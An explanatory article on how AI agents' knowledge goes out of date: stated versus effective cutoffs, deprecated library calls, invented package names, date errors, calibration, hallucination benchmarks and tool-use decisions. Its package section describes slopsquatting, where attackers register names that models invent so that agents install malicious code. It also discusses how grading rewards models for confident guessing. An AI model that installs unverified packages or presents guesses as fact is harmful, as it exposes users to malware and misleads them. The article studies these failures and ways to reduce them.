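Software, websites and laws keep changing after a model's training ends, so an agent's knowledge of them is always somewhat out of date. The age of that knowledge is the time between the training cutoff and the model's release, plus the time since release.

### Stated cutoffs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for a model released on 3 September, so the model's knowledge was four months old at release. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Jozefiak, in *How stale is your AI?*, collected these dates for 20 models in September 2026 and found a longer gap of 13 months for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers had published cutoffs for only 10 of the 20 models.

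Developers also keep selling older models. In September 2026, Anthropic still offered Claude Haiku 4.5, whose stated cutoff was 19 months old.

A model's "cutoff" can mean the date its training data ends or the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists the second date separately, as the "reliable knowledge cutoff". For Haiku 4.5 the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the data runs to July 2025. A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains only the first few reports about its final months. Kandpal and colleagues found that models recall thinly documented facts poorly.

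### Why the effective cutoff can be earlier

The *effective cutoff* is the date up to which a model's knowledge of a particular subject is in fact current. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated it by testing which dated version of a document a model predicts best. They took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they computed the model's *perplexity* on the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words):

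$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a lower value means that the model predicts the text better. Cheng and colleagues dropped the most extreme values in each month, averaged the rest, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. Versions of an article share most of their text, so the differences between months come largely from the passages that editors changed.

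For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. But RedPajama's lowest point was in mid-2019, almost four years before the March 2023 Wikipedia copy in its training data.

Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because a 2023 crawl also picks up pages that other sites copied from Wikipedia years earlier. Deduplication programs often miss copies that differ by a few edits or even just by spaces, so old versions accumulate. Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. The Pile deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and a model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff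 than one trained on the original.

The models in that study are old and small, and the method needs the probability of every token, which companies often do not provide for their strongest models. Researchers can instead ask models about events month by month. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 four-option questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy that starts at a high level, falls in a straight line and ends at a low level. Their "boundary" is the first month at the low level.

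| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | None given | April 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The two GPT models have boundaries later than their stated cutoffs, partly because of how the boundary is defined. A model that knew everything up to the end of April would reach the low level in May at the earliest. Li and colleagues also repeated the estimate on resampled questions. The middle 90% of the resulting dates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from March to June 2026, so its true boundary may be somewhat closer to its stated cutoff.

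A model's knowledge can also start to decline long before its stated cutoff. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested models' recall of the outcomes that followed given dates in economic history and found effective cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the companies' stated ones. A stated cutoff is therefore only a rough guide to how current a model is on any one subject.

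### Removed functions and wrong versions

Changes to software libraries cause different kinds of failure. Many old tutorials for pandas, the Python library for data tables, add a row with a function called `append`. The pandas developers first *deprecated* the function, so that it still worked but printed a warning, and then removed it in version 2.0. A model trained on years of tutorials may still write `append`. The program will run if the project uses version 1.5, but in version 2.0 it will stop with an error that names the missing function.

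Earlier models often used deprecated functions in the code they wrote. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested code completion across eight Python libraries and found deprecated calls at rates of 25–38%, according to the summary in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026).

More recent training data does not fully solve the problem, because many projects deliberately stay on old versions. The agent needs to know what was true in version 1.5 as well as what is true now, and training text mixes the two. Let $c$ be the code written so far, $a$ the next call and $v$ the library version. A model that learns from files without version labels picks up something close to an average over versions:

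$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_v P(a \mid c, v)\,P(v \mid c)$$

Suppose a library's developers renamed a parameter in version 2.0, and 80% of the training examples come from before the change. The model will give the old name a probability of about 0.8, whichever version the project uses. Telling the model "this project uses 2.0" helps only if it has learned which examples belong to which version, and most code files don't include the version number.

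Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LibEvoBench* on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They installed each version and recorded its functions and their parameters, then separated *stable* functions, which are identical in every version, from *evolving* ones, which the developers added, removed or changed. Without tools, the models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name a function from its description, and recall its parameters. The table shows average scores out of 100.

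| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Models scored lower on evolving functions in newer releases, while their scores on stable functions barely changed. Cipollone and colleagues report that closeness to the models' cutoffs does not explain the drop. Letting three of the models reason at length raised their PyTorch scores, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened at the same rate across releases.

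The gap could come from models confusing versions, but rarity would also lower the score, because a recently introduced function appears in less code than one that has existed for ten years. The errors in recalled parameters are more direct evidence of confusion, since roughly 6–14% of the parameters that models produced from memory were real ones from a different version of the library.

Such errors were very rare with whole functions. When the models got the function wrong, they mostly gave another real function from the same library, often a common one that works in nearly every version. The code then runs but may do something other than what the user needed.

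Models score lower on benchmarks that judge complete programs, though the models tested were older. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 39.9% of 116 version-specific Python problems when allowed ten attempts at each. On GitChameleon 2.0, a later, similar benchmark, the leading models of 2025 solved 48–51%. These tests specify which library version to use, but an agent starting a new project often picks the version itself and may pick an old one with known security holes.

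### Packages that do not exist

Programmers install libraries as packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name a package that has never existed. Outdated knowledge only partly explains this, since many of the names were never right, but both problems arise because the model relies on memory when a list of current packages is available.

*We Have a Package for You!* (2025) is the standard measurement of how often models name software packages that do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in answer to programming questions, then checked every package name against the registries' lists. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these names were each invented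 by only one model.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The lowest rate had barely changed in two years, at 3.63% compared with 3.59% in the earlier study. The large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least for the one open model tested.

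Churilov's first figures were about a quarter higher than the later ones, partly because correct code was counted as wrong. For example, a Python program that uses the package `scikit-learn` imports it as `sklearn`, so a simple name check can mistake it for an invented package. Other studies that rely on such checks may have the same fault.

Invented package names are a security risk because almost anyone can register a name that isn't taken. If an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, a developer or agent that follows a model's suggestion will install the attacker's code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, probably because they learned from the same tutorials and naming habits, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

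An agent is more exposed to invented package names than a chatbot because it can install packages without anyone reading the name first, and because it makes many requests. Sonnet 4.6 invented a name in 2.75% of answers. At that rate, the probability of at least one invented name in 100 independent requests of this kind is $1 - 0.9725^{100}$, or about 94%. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if someone has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error.

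Attackers have so far registered few of these names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, someone registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

Churilov tested single answers without tools, so the rates describe the models' memory and overstate the risk for an agent that checks a registry first. But checking that a package exists is not enough. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names they flagged as inventions were already registered, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. They added a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry entry. With both the registry check and the classifier, 76% of runs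 produced code free of invented packages.

### Misjudging the present date

If the date isn't in its context, a language model can only guess it from training text, most of which is years old. An agent that wrongly assumes the year is 2024 may add "2024" to a search query and get old pages, or treat an expired deadline as still open.

Telling a model the date is easy, but not every system does it. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, Claude's apps include the current date in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. The page also says that these prompts do not apply to the interface developers use to build their own products, so those developers have to supply the date themselves.

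Models tend to accept the date they receive, even a false one. Jia labelled economic data with a date several years off and asked for forecasts. The most affected models mentioned the false year in 86–100% of their answers. The false dates were in the past, and a model may be less likely to accept a date after its cutoff. Still, the result suggests that a wrong date in the harness can mislead an agent, even though a correct one helps.

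A model given the current date can still deny events that happened after its cutoff. The programmer Simon Willison, who follows changes to system prompts, noted that the one for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without that line, the model would deny it. Willison attributed the denial to the model's cutoff combined with its training on Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The true report resembled that false claim, which appeared many times in the training data.

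Anthropic lists August 2025 as the end of the training data for its 4.6 models, so the inauguration seven months earlier fell within the training period. The denial therefore fits the evidence that models' knowledge declines well before the stated cutoff. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable cutoff is January 2026.

The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026, contained a similar notice about events after that date. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The prompt, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, described these events and included instructions not to deny them and to check for newer information when search was available. Such notices work only for events that the company expects users to ask about.

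### Documentation, version numbers and test runs

The most common remedy for outdated knowledge is to put current documentation in the model's context. In LibEvoBench, adding a description of the needed function raised accuracy at filling in calls by 10–20 percentage points. This probably overstates how much documentation helps with version errors, because part of the gain came from making the task clearer. Without the description, the model had to guess the intended call from the surrounding code alone.

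A cleaner test uses functions that the model cannot have seen. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites a study in which supplying documentation for unseen functions in the programming language Rust raised success rates by up to 13.5%. The paper also warns that a model may not follow documentation that conflicts with what it learned in training.

When Cipollone and colleagues added only the exact version number to the description, the models changed some of their answers, but accuracy stayed about the same in every model family. The averaging account predicts this, since the number is little use to a model that never learned which functions belong to which version. But an agent can use the number to fetch the right documentation. Without it, the agent may fetch the page for the latest release and introduce a new error into an old project.

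Running the code catches removed functions and missing packages, because both stop the program, but it doesn't catch deprecated functions that still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested models on tasks that each had a current function and a deprecated one that still ran. Its best customised model solved 26.8% of the tasks when only the current function counted as correct, and 31.7% when either did. So about 15% of the solutions that would have passed a test run depended on a deprecated function. An agent could still catch some of these by reading the deprecation warnings that many libraries print, if the harness passes them on.

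| What the agent receives | Measured effect | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the needed function | 10–20 points more accurate | The model follows its memory instead |
| Documentation for unseen Rust functions | Up to 13.5% more successes | The page describes another version |
| Exact version number only | No clear gain | The model doesn't know what changed |
| Package check and classifier | 76% of runs free of invented names | A harmful package passes both checks |

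### What search fixes

The figures for LibEvoBench and for invented packages come from models without tools. Deployed agents can search, read installed code and see error messages, so they probably make fewer of these mistakes than the figures suggest. Companies are also encouraging models to search sooner. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison by elvec1o, shows that the system prompt for Opus 4.7 gained a section called "search_first" at the top of its instructions on behaviour.

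Search works well when something reveals a gap in the agent's knowledge, such as an error message that names a missing function, a user's question about yesterday's news, or a package that fails to install. The agent then has a reason to search and good search terms. What it finds lasts only for that conversation, as Jozefiak points out, unless the harness saves the result.

Most of the remaining failures show no sign of error. For example, a new version of a statistics library might change how a function handles missing values by default. If the agent calls the function in the familiar way, the program runs but the numbers are wrong. Cipollone and colleagues describe the same problem, in which familiar functions still run and so give the agent no reason to search.

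Questions from users can hide the need to search in the same way. *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns that models with search may not recognise questions that are only implicitly time-sensitive. For example, "What do I need to bring to vote?" contains no date or word such as "latest", and the model can answer fluently from what it learned about an earlier election, when the identification rules may have been different.

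When an agent's knowledge may be outdated, it is safer to have the harness check than to wait for the agent to suspect a problem. The harness can insert today's date into every run, read the installed version of each library from the project's files, load the matching documentation, and block any package that is not on an approved list. These steps take up some time and context space, but they work even when the agent is confident.

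## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

A harness can check package names and library versions because its developers know in advance that these go out of date. For most gaps in knowledge nobody has written a check, so the agent has to judge how far to trust its own answer. Researchers assess that judgement partly by measuring the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct.

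An agent needs confidence that is calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

### Why pre-training produces false answers

A model fresh from pre-training can be well calibrated and still make up facts. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates about the same probability. But it writes by picking a date according to these probabilities, so it states one as plainly as it would state Einstein's birthday, and that date is almost always wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text well should make such errors even under ideal conditions.

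Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this result at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They compared writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that writes can also sort, if a tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. When the model is calibrated and false statements far outnumber true ones, the two error rates are related by

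$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}.$$

Telling correct statements from incorrect ones is easy where the facts follow a pattern, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell whether a birthday it has never seen is correct, and it must therefore also make errors when it writes such birthdays. For such facts, the lower limit on the error rate is roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once to estimate how many more had not been seen at all. The result fits the steep drop in recall that Kandpal and colleagues measured for rare facts.

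The limit applies to models before post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers are avoidable, because a program that looks up answers in a table and writes "I don't know" when it finds none never makes anything up.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing beats declining whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way.

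They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question itself. The tester chooses a confidence level $t$ and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Declining scores zero, so a model should answer when this expression is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper's text gives 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds.) The expected score for answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points at 80% confidence, so the model should answer, and $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ at 70%, so it should decline.

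The same rule applies to an agent's actions. If a successful action gains $G$, a failed one loses $L$ and doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should act only when its probability of success $p$ is greater than $L/(L+G)$. If it can easily undo a change, $L$ is small and a guess is reasonable. If a mistaken deletion would do 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent needs to be more than 99% sure. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests and ranks AI models, makes a similar distinction between inventing facts and attempting code that might not work.

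The argument shows what the best strategy on a test is, but not that benchmarks caused real models to guess. Showing that would take an experiment that trained the same model under both scoring rules. Some indirect support comes from GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. But models differ enormously in how often they guess, even though their developers all compete on much the same benchmarks. The incentive is probably real, but developers still have a lot of freedom over how often their models guess.

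### Estimating confidence from the answers

The simplest estimate of a model's confidence in an answer uses *token probabilities*, averaging or multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to each token. This needs only one answer, but companies often don't provide the probabilities for their strongest models, and post-training can distort them. The estimate also mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. "The Boardwalk" and "a club called the Boardwalk" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability between them, so the estimate for either one understates the model's confidence in the fact.

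*Semantic entropy* removes the effect of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The tester asks the same question several times with some randomness, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. In the simplest version, if a share $p_m$ of the answers has meaning $m$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m.$$

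The measure is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they differ more. The table shows three invented sets of ten answers to the question of where Oasis played its first gig.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy of wordings | Entropy of meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk ten times, in five wordings used twice each | 1.61 | 0 |
| Boardwalk six times, Haçienda three times, Wembley once | 0.90 | 0.90 |
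| Haçienda ten times, in one wording | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the variety of wordings makes an answer the model is certain of look like a wild guess, and grouping the answers by meaning corrects this. The method fails in the third row because the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so the entropy is as low as it would be if the answer were right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how often a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The average was 79% for semantic entropy and 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. They designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and do not claim that it catches consistent errors.

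Outdated knowledge often produces consistent errors, because a model that learned a since-removed function from hundreds of tutorials will suggest it nearly every time. Asking several models does not always help, since all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names.

A model's answers can also vary for reasons other than missing knowledge. A question such as "When did the war end?" has many right answers until someone specifies the war. One group of methods in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* therefore clarifies the question and measures the disagreement again. Clarifying removes the disagreement caused by ambiguity, so whatever remains suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. When an agent is choosing a software library, its answers may differ simply because several libraries would work.

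A third approach, which works with any model, is to ask the model how confident it is. The model is given a question, sometimes with a proposed answer, and replies with a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". According to *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of post-trained models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, while Zhou and colleagues found that models are reluctant to express doubt. The survey suggests that training text may contain too few expressions of uncertainty. The model produces its stated confidence by predicting text, so the result can change with the phrasing of the request. A model with a firm false belief will also state high confidence in it.

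*Conformal prediction* gives a set of answers instead of a single confidence figure. The tester first runs the model on questions with known answers to see how large the set must be to include the right answer, say, 90% of the time. That rate is then guaranteed, on average, for new questions of the same kind. An agent in an unfamiliar codebase rarely faces questions like those in the test, and if the set contains nine possible functions, the agent can't determine from the set alone which one to call.

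### Signals inside the model

While a model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from these whether the answer will be right. They record the activations $h$ for many questions, mark each answer as right or wrong, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ in

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

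The output $\hat{p}$ is an estimated probability that the answer is correct. A probe takes little compute to run and doesn't depend on what the model says about its own uncertainty. But it needs access to the activations and many labelled examples, and it may learn a feature that correlates with correctness only in those examples. For instance, a probe trained on trivia might learn to detect famous people, which would be useless for judging database commands.

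Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside two of Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal of whether the model recognises a name. They sorted players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could recall facts about them. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active mainly for names the model knew, and others mainly for names it didn't.

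These features also affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers strengthened a "known" feature, the chat version of the model made up details about unfamiliar names, and when they strengthened an "unknown" feature, it declined questions about familiar ones. They had found the features in the version without chat training, so chat training seems to have used a signal that was already there.

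*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question contains a familiar name, "known" features suppress them and the model answers. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

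This can also go wrong without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones may work differently. But the Karpathy error fits the findings on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that recall depends on how many documents link two names, so a signal that responds to one familiar name should be least reliable when the name is common and the fact is obscure. Agents are often in this situation, such as when a model has read a great deal about pandas but perhaps almost nothing about a parameter that changed in the last release.

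### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks short factual questions about fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the procedure. The model has no tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident because declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct (accurate but not precise enough), incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and each model goes through them once. The *hallucination rate* is

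$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This measure is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The approximate figures are calculated from the published scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy appears as a range because the November article says only that it came second to Claude Fable 5.2.

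| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 65–79% | 59% | about 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't mean a model knows more. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the table and the fewest correct answers. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate of all, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

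A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it didn't decline any of the questions it got wrong. Fable 5.2 has a high rate but also the highest net score, at 67. Of its answers that are either right or wrong, about 13% are wrong, compared with about 4% for Argon.

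The measure has two other weaknesses. It counts every incorrect answer as a guess, including those the model gave with high confidence, such as outdated ones. It also can't detect needless caution. If a model declines a question it would have got right, the question counts as one it didn't answer correctly, which lowers the hallucination rate.

At least at Anthropic, models have improved much more in knowledge than in restraint. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the original questions correctly, and its net score of 4.8 implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. A year later, Opus 5.5 answered about 65% correctly on a revised set without the easiest questions, but its hallucination rate was 50%. The rate also depends on reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and 11% at high.

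A company's own hallucination rate for a model can differ greatly from a benchmark's figure of the same name. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. On AA-Omniscience, the model's rate was 50%. A gap that large almost certainly means the two tests measure different things.

Some of the change in grading that Kalai and colleagues called for has begun. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave low hallucination a weight of 5% in its main ranking of models, next to 10% for accuracy on the same test. This penalizes guessing, but it can also lower a strong model's score when it gives one more correct answer. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong and leaves 9 without a full answer. If it answered one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy would rise by one point,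 which would add 0.10 to its total score. But its hallucination rate would rise from $12/21$ (57%) to $12/20$ (60%), which would subtract 0.14, for a net loss of 0.04. A fixed deduction for each wrong answer, as in the net score, doesn't have this problem.

### Training models to decline

The direct way to teach a model to decline is to find out what it doesn't know and train it on refusals. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* did this by asking a chat model trivia questions several times each, marking the ones it could not answer reliably, and training it to say that it didn't know the answers to those. The trained model declined most of the questions beyond its knowledge, and its remaining answers were more accurate. It also refused some questions it could have answered, but training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced these refusals.

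Whether the needless refusals are worth it depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a model that always answers gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong. After training, it declines 24 of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 11 that it would have got right. It now has 59 right answers and 6 wrong ones. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, training helps when

$$59 - 6\lambda > 70 - 30\lambda,$$

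which means when $\lambda$ is above about 0.46. For medical doses the trained model is clearly better. For a list of ideas that someone will check anyway, the original is better. A tester can count needless refusals by making the model answer the questions it declined, which AA-Omniscience doesn't do.

Training a fixed habit of declining builds one threshold into the model, although different tasks need different ones. An alternative is to train the model to report its confidence accurately and let the harness or the user set the threshold. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a confidence $q$, and used the reward

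$$z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward works out as $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The model therefore does best when it reports $q = p$, its true chance of being right, and when it picks the answer with the highest $p$. With the usual reward, $z$ alone, the stated confidence makes no difference, so nothing discourages the model from always reporting 100%. Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration without a loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions outside the training set, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

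Training a model further on the facts it lacks is less promising. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information reduced false answers at first but later increased them.

### From single questions to long tasks

There is little evidence on whether calibration on quiz questions carries over to agents. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with less knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit work with tools, because they can tell which questions to pass to a tool, but they did not test this. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 62 to 59 on a set of Artificial Analysis's coding tasks, although its hallucination rate was more than four times as high. A model that often guesses can evidently still score well on coding. But coding benchmarks mostly score finished work and give little or no credit for stopping to ask, so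 they would not measure much of the benefit of good calibration.

The transfer may well be poor. A quiz presents each fact as a question, which gives the model an obvious point at which to decline, while an agent writing a program relies on dozens of facts without being asked whether it is sure of any of them.

An agent can also be perfectly calibrated on every step and still misjudge how likely the whole task is to succeed if it doesn't know which steps rely on the same fact. Errors compound differently when steps share a fact than when they rely on separate ones.

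False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks than in quizzes because most steps are correct. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and 10 of them are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones will raise about 58 alarms, of which only 8 are real. If the agent stops to ask its user each time, the user will probably soon start approving everything without looking.

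An agent's own earlier statements can also make it overconfident. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that GPT-4, after a wrong first answer, often added false claims to support it. GPT-4 recognised 87% of those claims as false when it was shown them separately. It is an old model, but this could happen in any run where a mistaken statement stays in the context and later steps build on it. A harness can reduce the risk by checking important claims in a fresh context, without the run's history. This won't help with a false belief stored in the weights, because the model will repeat it in the fresh context too.

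## Deciding when to look something up

A model taking a quiz can guess or decline to answer, but an agent can usually also look up the answer by searching the web, opening a file or querying a database. Each lookup takes time and money and may turn up nothing useful. *ToolGate* (2026) treats the choice as a *value-of-information* problem, an idea it traces to a 1966 paper by Howard. An agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected improvement in its result is worth more than the time and money needed to get it.

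### The look-up rule

Let $p_m$ be the agent's chance of success from memory, $p_t$ its chance with the tool, $V$ the value of success and $c$ the cost of the call. The agent should use the tool when

$$(p_t - p_m)\,V > c.$$

Suppose an agent scores 1 for success, loses 0.2 for calling a tool, and succeeds 90% of the time with the tool. If it would succeed 60% of the time from memory, the call raises its expected score by 0.3 before the 0.2 penalty, so the call is worth making. If it would succeed 80% of the time from memory, the call adds only 0.1 and isn't worth making. The two options are equal when the agent would succeed 70% of the time from memory.

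The agent has to act on its estimate of $p_m$, which may be wrong. If it estimates 0.85 when the true value is 0.6, the call appears to add only 0.05, so the agent skips a call that would have brought a net gain of 0.1. If it estimates 0.6 when the true value is 0.85, it makes a call that loses 0.15. But if it estimates 0.4 when the true value is 0.6, it loses nothing, because both numbers are below the break-even point of 0.7 and it makes the call either way. So calibration matters most near the break-even point.

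If a wrong answer does harm, $V$ should include the harm that a right answer avoids. Raising $V$ from 1 to 10 moves the break-even point from 70% to 88%, so the agent should look up many more things.

Deciding is hard because nobody observes $p_t - p_m$ directly. An agent that searched doesn't find out what it would have answered without searching, and *ToolGate* notes that a single run therefore can't reveal the exact value of a call.

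### Overuse and underuse

In *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should reason about what lies inside its knowledge boundary and search for what lies outside it. They treat reasoning as an internal tool, which retrieves what the model already knows, and search as an external one. *Tool overuse* means calling an external tool for something the model could have done itself, and *tool underuse* means relying on memory when the task needed an external tool. Because models know different things, a search that a small model needs may be unnecessary for a larger one.

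The revised version of the paper, *Position*, makes the stronger claim that an agent should use external tools only when it cannot reliably complete the task by reasoning over its current context. In its illustration, the agent relies on reasoning if its estimated chance of solving the task internally is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and otherwise uses a tool.

The look-up rule sets the best threshold at $\alpha = p_t - c/V$, which depends on the quality of the tool, the time and money it takes to use, and the stakes, as well as on what the model knows. An agent that is 95% sure of a drug dose should still check it if checking is easy and reliable. Wang and colleagues reject this kind of trade-off, partly because they think needless tool use holds back the development of a model's own abilities. That could be true during training, but it is a weak reason to skip a search afterwards, when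 the weights are normally fixed.

The original paper also assumes that everything the model knows is accurate. It therefore doesn't cover outdated knowledge, where the agent has an answer but still needs to search.

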